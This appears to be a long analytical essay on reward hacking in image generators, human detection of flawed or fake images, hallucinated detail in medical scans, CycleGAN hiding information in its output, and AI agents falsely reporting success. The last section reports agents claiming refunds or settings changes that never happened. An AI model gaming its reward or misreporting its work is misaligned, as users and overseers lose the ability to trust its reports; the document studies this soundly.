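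Someone looking at a draft image gets the useful information immediately, and waiting for it takes a second. An agent that waits for approval before deleting something gets a similar benefit only if the reviewer can tell a good deletion from a bad one and the work can be delayed.

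## Image experiments: flaws that people see and automated scores miss

Researchers have pushed image generators too hard in two ways. Some raise the guidance scale, which changes how the model samples but not the model itself. Others train the model further with reinforcement learning, in which an automated scorer rates the model's pictures and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring pictures more likely. In both kinds of experiment, the score can keep rising while the pictures get visibly worse.

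### Raising the guidance scale

In *Guidance Matters*, Xie, Shao and colleagues (2026) used Stable Diffusion XL, a diffusion model, to generate an astronaut riding a horse at four guidance scales. They rated each picture with HPS v2, a network trained on people's choices between images to predict which ones people prefer. The score rose from 31.45 at a scale of 5.5 to 32.23 at 10, 32.57 at 15 and 32.60 at 20, even though the picture had started to degrade.

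That gain of 1.15 points on a single prompt is large compared with what researchers usually get from better methods. Xie and colleagues tested eight alternatives to ordinary guidance, and the best raised the average HPS v2 score on a set of 100 prompts from 28.51 to 29.31. Ordinary guidance reached 29.30 on the same prompts when they raised its scale to about 15.

Several other scores had the same bias. ImageReward, which also predicts human preferences, rose with the guidance scale between 5.5 and 20, and so did CLIPScore, which measures how closely a picture matches its prompt. The newer HPS v3 showed the same tendency. PickScore, another preference predictor, didn't rise steadily with the scale, but Xie and colleagues still count it among the affected scores because of its results in their other comparisons.

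The Aesthetic Score, which rates how attractive a picture is, mostly moved the other way, falling from an average of 6.11 at a scale of 5.5 to 5.99 at about 15. It is calculated without the prompt, so it doesn't measure whether the picture contains an astronaut. FID, which compares generated pictures statistically with real ones, also got worse, rising from 13.56 to 14.21 on a set of 30,000 captions when the scale went from 5.5 to 10.8, while HPS v2 improved from 28.73 to 29.22.

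Scores rise partly because stronger guidance makes pictures fit their prompts better. On GenEval, which tests whether the requested objects appear in the right number, color and position, Stable Diffusion XL scored 55.8% at a guidance scale of 5.5 and 59.6% at about 14. The rest of the rise seems to come from color. Xie and colleagues changed only the saturation of 20 real photographs, and HPS v2 and ImageReward scores each rose significantly with saturation for 14 of them. No generator was involved, so better prompt matching can't explain this result.

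Xie and colleagues suspect that the scorers picked up this bias from people, who tend to like colorful images. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) similarly suggests that some of its own results may arise because people choosing among six pictures give too much weight to a striking style. If so, the scorers learned that a little more color often improves ordinary pictures, then applied this to pictures where it no longer holds.

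### A method built to win on scores

Xie and colleagues designed their own method, Transcendent Diffusion Guidance (TDG), to show how easily a method could benefit from the bias. TDG blanks out a random half of the prompt, predicts the noise from what remains, and uses this weaker prediction alongside the usual two to steer the picture. They searched for the combination of settings that most often beat ordinary guidance on HPS v2. On 3,200 prompts, TDG won 67% of the HPS v2 comparisons with ordinary guidance at a scale of 5.5.

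They then worked out how much of this success came from stronger guidance. At each step, they split a method's change to the noise prediction into a part along the ordinary guidance direction and a part at right angles to it. The length of the first part gives an effective guidance scale. TDG's was about 8.3, although its nominal scale was 5.5. Against ordinary guidance at 8.3, TDG won only 47% of the comparisons, so it had mostly been a more complicated way of raising the guidance scale.

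The bias also penalized APG, a method other researchers had designed to remove the oversaturation that strong guidance causes. On the 100-prompt set, APG won only 20% of HPS v2 comparisons with ordinary guidance at the same effective scale of about 15. Its average score was 28.70, against 29.30 for ordinary guidance, so a developer relying on HPS v2 alone would have rejected APG.

Xie and colleagues judged the damage by looking at the pictures and reported no panel of human raters. *Guidance Matters* therefore shows that scores rise with guidance, but it doesn't measure how much people dislike the results or at what guidance scale they start to dislike them.

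The visible damage is well documented. In *Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency*, Song and Lai (2025) attribute oversaturation and unrealistic artifacts to redundant information that builds up in the broad, slowly varying parts of the image during sampling. They reduced both problems in five diffusion models by giving that information less weight. Because a change to the sampling helped, the models had presumably learned what natural colors look like, which fits the earlier theoretical point that some overcooking comes from the sampler.

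### Training a generator on a flawed score

Reinforcement learning is a harsher test because it changes the model. A user can undo too much guidance by lowering one number, but a developer who has trained a model too far needs an earlier copy of it. *Do Less, Achieve More* (2026) traces discussion of this problem back to DDPO, an early method for training diffusion models by reinforcement learning. The paper on DRaFT, a method that follows the scorer's gradient directly, reports that training left visual patterns specific to each scorer. *PAST* (August 2026) still calls the problem unresolved.

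Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, compared what different scores do to the same model. They trained Janus-Pro, an image generator, in a small and a large version (1 billion and 7 billion parameters). In separate runs they rewarded it with:

- HPS, the preference predictor that Xie and colleagues also tested;
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present;
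- ORM, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt;
- HPS and Grounding DINO together.

Each run lasted about 3,000 training steps, and Hong and colleagues also tracked scores they weren't using as rewards. The model generally improved on its own reward and on closely related scores, and got worse on others. Training on HPS raised aesthetic ratings but lowered ratings for having the right objects in the right arrangement. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM did the reverse. With HPS as the only reward, the small model's scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200.

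The pictures changed in ways that matched the rewards. HPS training produced vivid backgrounds and oversaturated color but made the objects worse. Training on the detector or on ORM produced simple scenes with the requested object in the middle, where an object detector can easily identify it. Combining HPS with the detector made the gains steadier, but the pictures still looked saturated and unrealistic.

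Hong and colleagues found structural artifacts whatever the reward, including tennis rackets bent into impossible shapes, people with duplicated limbs, and a human body merged with a bear's head. None of the rewards reliably penalized these artifacts. A detector can still identify a badly bent racket, and an extra arm doesn't make a picture less vivid.

### Testing the scorers on malformed pictures

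Hong and colleagues tested for this blind spot with 202 pairs of pictures. Both pictures in a pair were made from the same prompt, and people had judged one free of artifacts and the other not. A scorer got one point for rating the clean picture higher, half a point for a tie and nothing otherwise. Guessing would average about 0.50 points per pair.

| Scorer | Clean picture higher | Tie | Flawed picture higher | Accuracy |
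|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward (quality and prompt match) | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

With 202 pairs, the accuracy of random guessing would typically vary by about 0.035 in either direction, so HPS is indistinguishable from guessing. MANIQA and the Aesthetic Score did worse than guessing by more than twice that margin, so a model trained on either could be pushed toward artifacts. ORM and Grounding DINO mostly failed in a milder way, by giving both pictures the same score, which would push a model neither toward the flawed picture nor away from it.

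The Aesthetic Score was the best of the preference and quality scores at resisting oversaturation in the guidance experiment, and Xie and colleagues call it fair because it depends only on the image. But a developer who adopted it to avoid garish colors would have chosen one of the worst scores for detecting malformed limbs.

The test shows that automated scorers miss many defects that people have already found. It doesn't measure how good people are at finding artifacts, because people supplied the labels. Their answers count as correct by definition, and a flaw that nobody noticed could not have been labeled.

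### What ArtifactReward changed

Hong and colleagues created ArtifactReward, the scorer at the bottom of the table. It uses Qwen2.5-VL, an existing AI model that can answer questions about images, with a prompt asking whether a picture contains artifacts. The score is the probability that the model assigns to "no" rather than "yes."

Hong and colleagues optimized only the wording of the question. They began with a simple question about unrealistic artifacts and tried it on about 200 pictures, some clean and some flawed. An automatic procedure collected the pictures the model misjudged, used them to diagnose the question's faults and rewrite it, and kept the versions that best separated clean pictures from flawed ones. After several rounds, the question mentioned irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and included an instruction to ignore deliberately surreal styles.

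An accuracy of 0.80 from about 200 labeled pictures is impressive and supports the argument that people can repair a scorer with little labeling once they can recognize a failure. However, Hong and colleagues don't say whether the pictures used to tune the question were separate from the 202 test pairs. If the two sets overlap, 0.80 is too high. Even if they don't, ArtifactReward gave the flawed picture the higher score in 39 pairs, nearly one in five.

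They then added ArtifactReward to each training run. The table shows realism ratings from 0 to 1 for the runs with HPS. GPT-4o, another AI model, gave the ratings.

| | Small Janus-Pro | Large Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Trained on HPS | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Trained on HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.58 | 0.66 |

HPS training alone made the large model's pictures less realistic but the small model's more realistic, which suggests that a flawed score can still help a generator with a lot of room to improve. Adding ArtifactReward raised realism in both models. It also lowered the aesthetic rating, from 0.61 to 0.55 in the small model, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated color. Realism improved with the other rewards too.

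AI models made all these ratings, and Hong and colleagues didn't report having people compare the retrained models. Many automated judges had just failed the artifact test, so the pictures may not have improved as much as the ratings did. ArtifactReward is also now part of the generator's training objective. With longer training, the generator could in principle learn to produce flaws that ArtifactReward overlooks, and developers would then have to retune the question. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes research in which repeatedly retraining scorers on new human feedback slowed overoptimization, but each round helped less than the one before.

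### How people voted as the score rose

*GDRO* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a different experiment that includes human votes. It studied FLUX.1, a diffusion model trained to put legible words into pictures. The reward was based on how accurately a text-recognition program could read the words. A training method called Flow-GRPO raised the reward by making the lettering enormous, which left the rest of the picture unnatural.

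People chose the best picture from four versions of the model. For overall quality, the original FLUX.1 won 33% of the votes, while Flow-GRPO won 18% when trained to a text score of 0.87 and 8% when trained to 0.95. The extra training rarely improved text accuracy in a way people noticed, since they called the trained models a tie in 83% of the votes on it.

The fourth version, trained with the team's own method, GDRO, also reached 0.87, but it received 34% of the quality votes, nearly twice Flow-GRPO's share at the same score. So the damage from training depends on the method used as well as the score reached.

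UnifiedReward detected only some of the damage. Its style rating fell from 3.26 for the original model to 3.18 and then 3.05 as Flow-GRPO training continued. Its rating for how well the pictures matched their prompts rose slightly at first, from 3.26 to 3.29, while the model's share of human votes on the same question fell from 27% to 17%.

*GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) traced part of Flow-GRPO's trouble to a faulty safeguard. The training algorithm calculates the ratio of a sampling step's probability under the new model to its probability under the old one, and is supposed to limit the update when that ratio is too far from 1. In these image models the ratio tends to fall below 1, so the upper limit rarely takes effect and overconfident updates toward high-scoring pictures go unrestricted. With the ratio corrected, training reached a comparable proxy score, while a second,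 more trusted score that had kept falling under Flow-GRPO stayed steady.

A KL penalty for moving away from the learned prior also reduces the damage, but GRPO-Guard reports that it can slow improvement in both the proxy and real quality. Stopping training early has a similar drawback if developers stop while real quality is still improving.

### Why scores and quality come apart

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) precisely defines this failure, which it calls reward hacking. The definition starts with the set of pictures that people would find acceptable for a given prompt. A picture is reward-hacked if it scores higher on at least one reward than any acceptable picture could, and if people would judge it worse than every acceptable picture. This is stricter than saying that the score rose while quality fell, because a picture can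 get somewhat worse and remain acceptable.

Ba and colleagues propose two causes. The first is that the highest score an acceptable picture can reach varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose the best acceptable picture of a gray pebble scores 0.7 and the best acceptable picture of fireworks scores 0.9. Training that aims at 0.9 for both will push the pebble past 0.7, where all the pictures are unacceptable, perhaps because the pebble glows. The researchers generated 50 pictures for each of 20 prompts and found that the range of scores did differ between prompts.

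The formula that Ba and colleagues criticize doesn't quite fit this account. It subtracts the reward from a constant target and minimizes the difference. The constant doesn't affect the direction of training, so targets of 0.7 and 0.9 would produce the same updates. The problem is that training keeps pushing for more reward after a prompt reaches its ceiling. They also tried giving each reward its own limit for each prompt, without the rest of their method. Only 10.8% of pictures then improved on all four rewards, compared with 12.4% to 13.4% for ordinary weighted combinations and 17.1% for the full method. Different ceilings may well contribute to reward hacking, but setting limits to match them was not enough to fix it.

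The second proposed cause is weak scorers. Ba and colleagues measured how often four scorers correctly predicted which of two pictures people preferred. CLIP, which compares pictures with text, was right 60% of the time, HPS 73%, and ICT and HP 88% each. During training, HPS caused visible damage first, then CLIP, while ICT and HP remained stable. This supports the explanation, but ICT, HP and one of the two test datasets come from earlier work led by the same first author, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

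A score that predicts ordinary preferences well can also fail to catch artifacts. HPS was right 73% of the time in Ba and colleagues' test but 53% of the time on Hong and colleagues' pairs. A developer could reasonably choose HPS for its record on ordinary pictures and get almost no protection against the flawed pictures that training later produces.

### Catching the damage during training

Ba and colleagues found that summary statistics didn't reliably reveal the damage either. They followed one prompt through training, generating 50 pictures at each checkpoint. Human experts dated the start of the reward hacking to step 200 and attributed it to HPS, one of the four rewards. Neither the average scores nor their spread showed anything unusual at that point. The KL divergence from a reference distribution jumped, but it did so for all four rewards at once, so it couldn't be used to tell which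 one was responsible. The statistics also varied so much between prompts that no general threshold would have worked.

Looking at the pictures did work. Ba and colleagues collected examples of the damage typical of each reward, such as the vertical stripes and excessive saturation caused by HPS, and had an AI model compare new pictures with them every 100 steps. GPT-4o's verdicts matched those of human experts on 90.5% of 200 samples. When the model flagged HPS at step 200, the system removed that reward and returned to the checkpoint from step 100. At step 600 the model flagged CLIP, and training resumed from step 500.

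Developers need to catch damage early, when it still looks mild, because Ba and colleagues found that training is difficult to rescue once the damage is pronounced. Checking every 100 steps caught the damage quickly, and returning to a saved copy reversed it completely, with about 100 steps of work lost each time. Ten annotators compared pictures for 300 prompts and preferred the final model to the original, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, 76% of the time. Strong pressure can evidently improve a generator when developers choose good scorers, watch the output and can return to an earlier copy.

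The AI checker worked because people had already recognized each kind of damage and supplied examples. In the other experiments, too, people found the flaws by looking at the pictures, and their opinions weren't part of the reward. The generator's own score kept rising, which gave the developers no reason to stop, and adding more scores helped only partly because many of them missed the same defects. The flawed pictures were harmless because a person outside the training loop could see the problem before anyone relied on the result.

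### How the learned concepts held up

Guidance did surprisingly little harm to the concepts the model had learned. On GenEval, Stable Diffusion XL drew a single requested object correctly about 99% of the time at a guidance scale of 5.5 and every time at about 14. Its success with two objects rose from 76% to 79%. Strong guidance ruined the color and finish of pictures whose subject was still recognizable. This supports Grace's view that a system can learn a concept well enough to withstand moderate pressure and a fair amount more.

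Reinforcement learning changed the content of the pictures more, as the merged bear and the duplicated limbs show. Soares's doubt about whatever a system rates most highly looks stronger here, since the highest-scoring pictures were often not the best. But these runs don't show what Janus-Pro had learned about limbs. The rewards came from separate scorers, and a generator that draws arms correctly can lose the ability if training never penalizes a third arm. We also can't rank the two kinds of pressure, because neither Xie and colleagues nor Hong and colleagues reported how far their pictures had moved from the learned prior, as measured by KL divergence.

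None of the experiments planted flaws to estimate how likely people are to notice them. The researchers knew something might be wrong and often had an undamaged picture beside the damaged one. Someone who sees a single picture for a few seconds has neither advantage.

Most of the prompts were also for familiar things such as horses, trains, handbags and toasters. The experiments don't test the critic's prediction about a model that has never seen faces, because the researchers all started with models trained on broad collections of images.

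## Where viewers miss flaws in images, and where images cannot be recalled

Several large studies have shown people a picture on its own and tested whether they could tell if it was generated or a photograph. The studies didn't ask people whether the picture was flawed.

### Telling generated pictures from photographs

Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, collected judgments from 50,444 visitors to a public website, who saw one picture at a time and marked it as real or AI-generated. The main phase used 149 photographs and 450 pictures from Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion. Visitors were right about 76% of the time on the generated pictures and 74% on the photographs. These averages leave out pictures that more than 90% of visitors judged correctly, nearly all of which were generated, so people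 would probably do better on an unselected set.

Visitors were more accurate when they looked longer. They correctly identified 72% of generated pictures after one second, 77% after five and 82% after twenty. One picture fooled 73% of viewers at one second but only 30% at twenty. Looking at 1,000 pictures for twenty seconds each would take more than five and a half hours, and viewers would still mistake 18% of the generated ones for photographs.

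Visitors could explain why they thought a picture was generated, and 61% of their comments mentioned anatomy, such as odd hands, eyes or teeth. Only 21% mentioned objects that couldn't work as shown, although the researchers found such objects in 59% of the harder pictures. A longer look also helped most with flaws in objects. One picture showed a tennis racket with a lopsided frame and slack strings, and 46% of viewers thought it was a photograph. The racket looked much like the bent ones that Hong and colleagues got from reinforcement learning.

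Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, tested newer generators. Their 1,664 participants each judged 20 portraits from a pool of 70 photographs and 140 pictures made with ChatGPT-4o or Imagen 3. Average accuracy was 85.2%. Among phone users, those who said they relied on texture scored about 4 points higher than otherwise similar people. Scores were also 2.4 points higher for those who looked for a painting-like appearance and 1.9 points higher for those who went by feeling.

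Accuracy varied with both the checker and the generator. Participants on computers did 3.65 points better than those on phones, and accuracy on phones fell by about 0.6 points for each year of age. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), which appears to use data from the same experiment, gives an accuracy of 88.9% on Imagen 3 portraits and 80.4% on ChatGPT-4o portraits.

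Other studies report much lower figures. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025), in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, found 62% accuracy among more than 12,500 players of an online quiz. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, found 54% accuracy among 165 people, on pictures he chose for their difficulty.

Selection probably explains a good part of this spread. Kamali and colleagues generated at least 11 new pictures for each of 39 of their original prompts and kept all of them. The pictures they had originally selected were harder to recognize than 84% of the new ones. Anyone who makes a dozen pictures and posts the most convincing one selects in the same way, so the audience sees a picture whose flaws, if any, are hard to spot.

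Training helps somewhat. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, gave 32 US government intelligence analysts a 30-minute lesson on the typical flaws of generated pictures. The analysts judged 40 pictures before the lesson and 40 after it, with unlimited time. Their accuracy started at 72% and rose by 9 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 15.4). Most of the improvement came from analysts rejecting fewer real photographs. Accuracy on those rose by 14.2 points, which implies a gain of only about 4 points on generated pictures, since each kind made up about half the set.

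### Missing a fake and missing a flaw

All of these studies measure how well people spot fakes, but none directly measures how well they spot defects, and a high or low score on one task doesn't imply the same on the other. The studies count a miss when a viewer takes a flawless generated portrait for a photograph, even though the portrait is what its user wanted. A viewer who marks a picture as generated because the skin looks waxy gets full credit, even if they overlooked a sixth finger.

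Someone using an image generator already knows that the picture is generated, and wants to know whether anything is wrong with it. So we can't use the 76% from the website study as the detection probability in the earlier formulas. The probability of detecting a defect could be higher or lower.

The website study offers some indirect evidence. The researchers examined the 218 pictures that fewer than 80% of visitors had judged correctly and recorded the flaws in each one. Visitors recognized pictures with anatomical flaws as generated 65% of the time, and those with flawed objects 64% of the time, so they mistook these pictures for photographs about a third of the time. Some of them may have noticed the flaw and still believed the picture was real. The figure also comes only from hard pictures, so it probably overstates how often people miss flaws in general. Glaring colors from too much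 guidance would presumably be much easier to notice.

Researchers could test this directly by telling viewers that every picture is generated, planting flaws in some of the pictures, and asking viewers to mark what is wrong.

### Lost variety

Some flaws show up only across several images, so a viewer can't find them by studying one. Suppose 60% of the cups in a generator's training data are white, but training has narrowed the generator until every cup it draws is white. A single white cup looks normal. If the generator had kept the original variety, though, it would draw ten white cups in a row only 0.6% of the time, so a person who sees all ten has good reason to suspect a problem.

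*It's Never Too Late* (Harrington, Koepke and colleagues, 2026) reports that repeated samples from the same prompt vary surprisingly little in two widely used image generators, SDXL-Turbo and FLUX.1 schnell. Guidance can contribute to this loss of variety by making the distribution too narrow, as in Bradley and Nakkiran's one-dimensional example.

Reinforcement learning also reduces variety, which *DiverseGRPO* (2025) traces to scorers that rate each picture on its own. The average score E[r] does not depend on how the pictures relate to each other, so a generator can maximize it by drawing the single highest-scoring picture every time. Only the KL penalty favors keeping the rest of the distribution. *DiverseGRPO* shows generated characters with nearly identical faces, seen from nearly identical angles.

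This is uncomfortably close to Yudkowsky's example of values that leave out boredom. Each picture of the same attractive face may deserve its score, but a scorer that rates one picture at a time can't detect the repetition. The original generator learned variety from its data, as Grace would expect, but later training on a score that ignores variety can remove it.

The loss of variety is not inevitable, though. *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (2025) compared two kinds of training algorithm on pictures of hippopotamuses, octopuses, snails and cheetahs. PPO, a standard algorithm, produced the least variety for all four animals. The best version of LOOP, which compares each picture's score with the average of others from the same prompt, scored highest and kept much more variety.

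Developers can also easily detect lost variety in a batch of pictures if they look for it. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) measures variety by averaging the distance between pairs of generated pictures. Harrington and colleagues recovered variety in models that had already lost it by adjusting the random noise from which generation starts, without retraining the models. The loss is therefore at least partly reversible, but a user who generates only one picture won't notice it.

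### Narrow taste

A scorer can favor a narrow range of pictures without anybody noticing, as long as users ask for conventionally attractive ones. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, tested what happens when users ask for something else. They had an AI model, Qwen3-VL, rewrite 300 ordinary captions to request qualities that scorers usually penalize, such as blur, poor lighting or negative emotions. They generated pictures from both versions of each caption, then tested whether scorers could identify which picture fit the rewritten caption better. Qwen3-VL also supplied the correct answers, and its judgments agreed strongly with those of human raters.

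HPS v3, the newer version of the preference predictor in the guidance experiments, chose correctly only 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing. HPS v2.1 was right 57% of the time and PickScore 85%. CLIP, which has no training on preferences, was right 91% of the time, so the captions were not too complicated for a small model to follow. HPS v3 apparently scored the prettier picture higher even when the other one matched the caption.

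Training can give generators the same bias toward conventional beauty. DanceFlux is a version of FLUX.1 trained with reinforcement learning to match human preferences. In about 64% of cases, the picture it made from the rewritten caption fit that caption no better than the picture it made from the original caption. Google's Nano Banana handled both kinds of request well, so developers don't have to give up conventional beauty to preserve other styles.

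Guo and colleagues point out that Fauvism, Expressionism and abstract art were all rejected before they were recognized. They also found that HPS v3 gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* a score of 5.23, while AI pictures in a conventionally attractive style can score between 10 and 15. HPS v3 was trained mainly on photographs and AI pictures, so the small share of paintings in its training data may explain some of the gap. Guo and colleagues answer that the cause matters little to someone who wants such a picture, because a generator trained on these scores will learn to avoid styles that score low.

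Part of the problem is how HPS v3's developers chose their data. They accepted only annotators whose choices matched those of professional artists at least 80% of the time, and trained only on pairs where confidence in the annotators' agreement exceeded 95%. This makes the labels more reliable but removes the disagreements that would reveal unusual tastes. The scorer somewhat resembles the cautious one proposed in the debate about faces, which would reward only confident approval. Here, caution also penalized unusual pictures that were exactly what the user had requested.

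When a user asks for a bleak, blurry street and gets a glossy one, they see the failure at once. But developers will miss it if they test the generator only on requests for attractive pictures, however carefully they inspect the results.

### Invented detail in medical scans

Medical scans show most clearly why realism is weak evidence of accuracy. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) explains that a complete MRI scan would take several hours. Hospitals therefore take fewer measurements and use software to reconstruct the image. Several images may fit the same measurements, and software with a learned prior will tend to produce one that looks typical of its training data.

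A toy scanner that records only the sum of two neighboring points shows the difficulty. Brightness values of 4 and 4 give a sum of 8, and so do 1 and 7. If the prior favors smooth tissue, the software will reconstruct 4 and 4 in both cases, and a real bright spot will disappear. More generally, if A stands for the measuring process and

A(anatomy + detail) ≈ A(anatomy)

then the measurements can't show whether the detail is present. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) tested this by pasting realistic details into brain MRI images and simulating the measurements. The reconstruction barely changed, so the added details were lost. Nobody could have found them by studying the reconstructed image.

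*Triggering hallucinations* gives examples of both kinds of error. One reconstruction added a fold to a brain, and another removed the evidence of a torn meniscus, a piece of cartilage in the knee. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026) examined CT images in which software had added a false structure resembling plaque and had shown fatty tissue as air. Radiologists learn to look for even small amounts of air, so showing fat as air could lead to a wrong diagnosis. The researchers found these errors by comparing the output with a reference image of normal resolution.

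*Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) distinguishes visible artifacts, which a viewer can often identify from the reconstruction alone, from plausible but false details, which a viewer can find only by comparing the reconstruction with the true image. A smoother, more convincing reconstruction may contain fewer visible artifacts but just as many false details.

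It is less clear how often this harms patients. In *Deep learning reconstruction for detection of liver lesions*, two readers looked for lesions in CT images reconstructed with deep learning or with a conventional method. Across three radiation doses, they marked 59 false lesions in the deep-learning images and 64 in the conventional ones. They found 83% of the real lesions with either method at the standard dose, but only 58.9% with deep learning at the low dose. The two methods did not differ significantly at any dose.

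Deep learning therefore didn't noticeably mislead these readers, but it also didn't recover what was lost at the lower dose. The study counts readers' mistakes, including misreadings of real blood vessels and bile ducts, so it doesn't give a rate for invented anatomy. That rate probably also depends on the scan. *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands*, a review, warns that the risk of invented or missing detail increases as scanners take fewer measurements.

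*HalluGen* (2025) describes a test set built from 1,450 MRI slices, in which each altered image contains one to three planted false patches. The set includes the true version of each image and a record of where the patches are, so researchers can count how many a checker finds.

### Information hidden in the pixels

A picture can also contain practically invisible information, even when nothing in it looks wrong. An early example involved CycleGAN, which uses one network to translate a picture into another kind and a second network to translate it back. Training penalizes the first network if its output doesn't look like the second kind of picture, and both networks if the final picture doesn't match the original.

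Suppose the system's first network turns an aerial photograph into a street map, and its second turns the map back into a photograph. An ordinary map doesn't show every tree and roof, so the second network can't recover them from the visible map alone. The first network can add a faint pattern to the map that encodes the missing details. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017) is named for this behavior, since steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary. *Recent Advances of Image Steganography with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019), a survey, credits Chu and colleagues with first describing CycleGAN's training as a way of hiding information.

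Training rewarded accurate reconstruction of the original image from the map, and the check on the map covered only its appearance. Hiding details in the map was a good way to satisfy both requirements, and the network did not need a plan to deceive anyone. A similar gap between what training rewards and what people inspect could produce hidden signals in other systems. Training an ordinary text-to-image generator encourages such signals less, because no second network has to recover hidden information from the image.

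### Deleting a draft and recalling a published picture

In the cases so far, someone who missed a flaw could still delete the picture if another person pointed it out. Once other people have seen a picture and acted on it, deleting it may not help much. In December 2025, after a minor earthquake in England, someone posted an AI-generated picture showing severe damage to the Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster. Kamali and colleagues recount the case in their study of intelligence analysts. Network Rail stopped trains for safety inspections, which delayed 32 services. Trains could run again afterwards, but deleting the picture could not give passengers back the time they had lost.

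Intimate pictures are a harder case, because the harm may continue for as long as copies exist. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, covers sexual images shared without the consent of the person shown, including images made with AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began enforcing the Act's rules for online platforms a year later. According to the FTC's *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026), a platform must remove the picture and any identical copies it knows about within 48 hours of a valid request, or it may have to pay up to $53,088 per violation.

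The 48 hours begin with the request, so they don't include the time before the victim discovers the picture. If 100 people an hour are viewing it, another 4,800 may see it before the deadline. The duty to remove identical copies may not cover a cropped version, and a platform can't delete a file that someone has saved to a phone. Removal is valuable because it limits further spread, but it doesn't restore the victim's privacy.

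Recognizing the picture as a fake doesn't solve the problem either. A viewer may notice a distorted hand and correctly conclude that the scene never happened, but the person shown still has to live with friends and colleagues having seen it. The user who made the picture may consider it a complete success. Draft images seem harmless partly because they usually affect only the person judging them. Somebody has to stop an intimate image before it is published, or a private file before an agent sends it to a stranger, because the sender no longer controls it afterward.

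## Agent experiments: failures concealed by the agent's own report

People who judge a generated picture can look at the picture itself, but someone who asks an agent to refund a ticket or change a setting often sees only the agent's message saying that it has done so. If the message is false, reading it more carefully won't reveal that.

Researchers can measure how often this happens by checking the agent's report against a record that the user doesn't have. They put the agent in a simulated environment, such as an airline's booking system with invented customers, and give it a task whose correct result they know. When the agent stops, a program compares the final state of the database with the correct one. If the two don't match but the agent told the user it had finished the task, the run is a false success.

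Researchers can use this design to estimate a detection probability without planting failures. The database check counts the failures that happened, including those a user would have missed.

*OfficePrism* (2026), a test of agents on office tasks, shows that a small error can cause a false success. In one task, the agent had to turn off a user's automatic email reply. It sent the setting as the text "False" instead of the logical value false, then reported success, so the user had no reason to look further. Only a database check that distinguished text from logical values caught the failure.

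### A refund that never happened

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, looked for false success in 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a test in which simulated customers of an airline, a retailer or a telecom company ask an agent for help. The runs came from a public leaderboard and covered eight model families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Qwen. The agents succeeded in 8,146 runs and failed in 1,730.

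In one of Advani's examples, an airline agent tells a customer that it has updated a reservation and refunded $686 to the customer's card, but the database has no record of either action. The benchmark scores the run as a failure because the final state differs from the one the task required. Advani's labeling program then searches the agent's last message for two kinds of wording. Words such as "successfully" or a stated refund amount count as a claim of completion, while "unable to process" or an offer to transfer the customer to a person counts as an admission of failure. This message contains only the first kind, so it is a false success.

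Suppose refunds from this airline normally take five business days to arrive. The customer has no reason to check before then, and may never check at all. Once somebody notices, the airline can easily fix the error by paying the $686. If the agent had said that it couldn't process the refund, the customer could have asked a person to do it the same day.

### How often agents claimed success falsely

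| | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,797 | 4,029 | 4,050 |
| Failed runs | 393 | 895 | 442 |
| Failures reported as successes | 45% | 48% | 3% |
| Failures the agent admitted | 38% | 28% | 79% |
| Ambiguous | 17% | 24% | 18% |

These figures give a rough probability that a customer who relies on the agent's last message would detect a failure. In retail, the customer would detect 28% to 52% of failures, depending on how they interpreted the ambiguous messages. In telecom, the range is 79% to 97%.

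Suppose such a customer accepts every successful run and every false success, and queries everything else. About 11% of the airline runs they accept would be failures, and about 12% of the retail runs, compared with 0.4% in telecom. The agents failed on about 22% of all airline and retail tasks, so querying the runs where they admitted failure or hesitated would cut the failure rate among accepted runs by about half.

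False successes ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, with the two Claude models at 30–35%. Qwen3-Max-Thinking writes out its reasoning before it answers, but Advani found that this reasoning tended to contain arguments that the action should have worked rather than checks on whether it had. A model that seldom fails could have a high share of false successes among its failures and still produce few of them.

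The labels seem reasonably accurate. In a sample of 200 failures, a human reader agreed with the labeling program on 91.5%, although the sample excluded runs the program marked as ambiguous.

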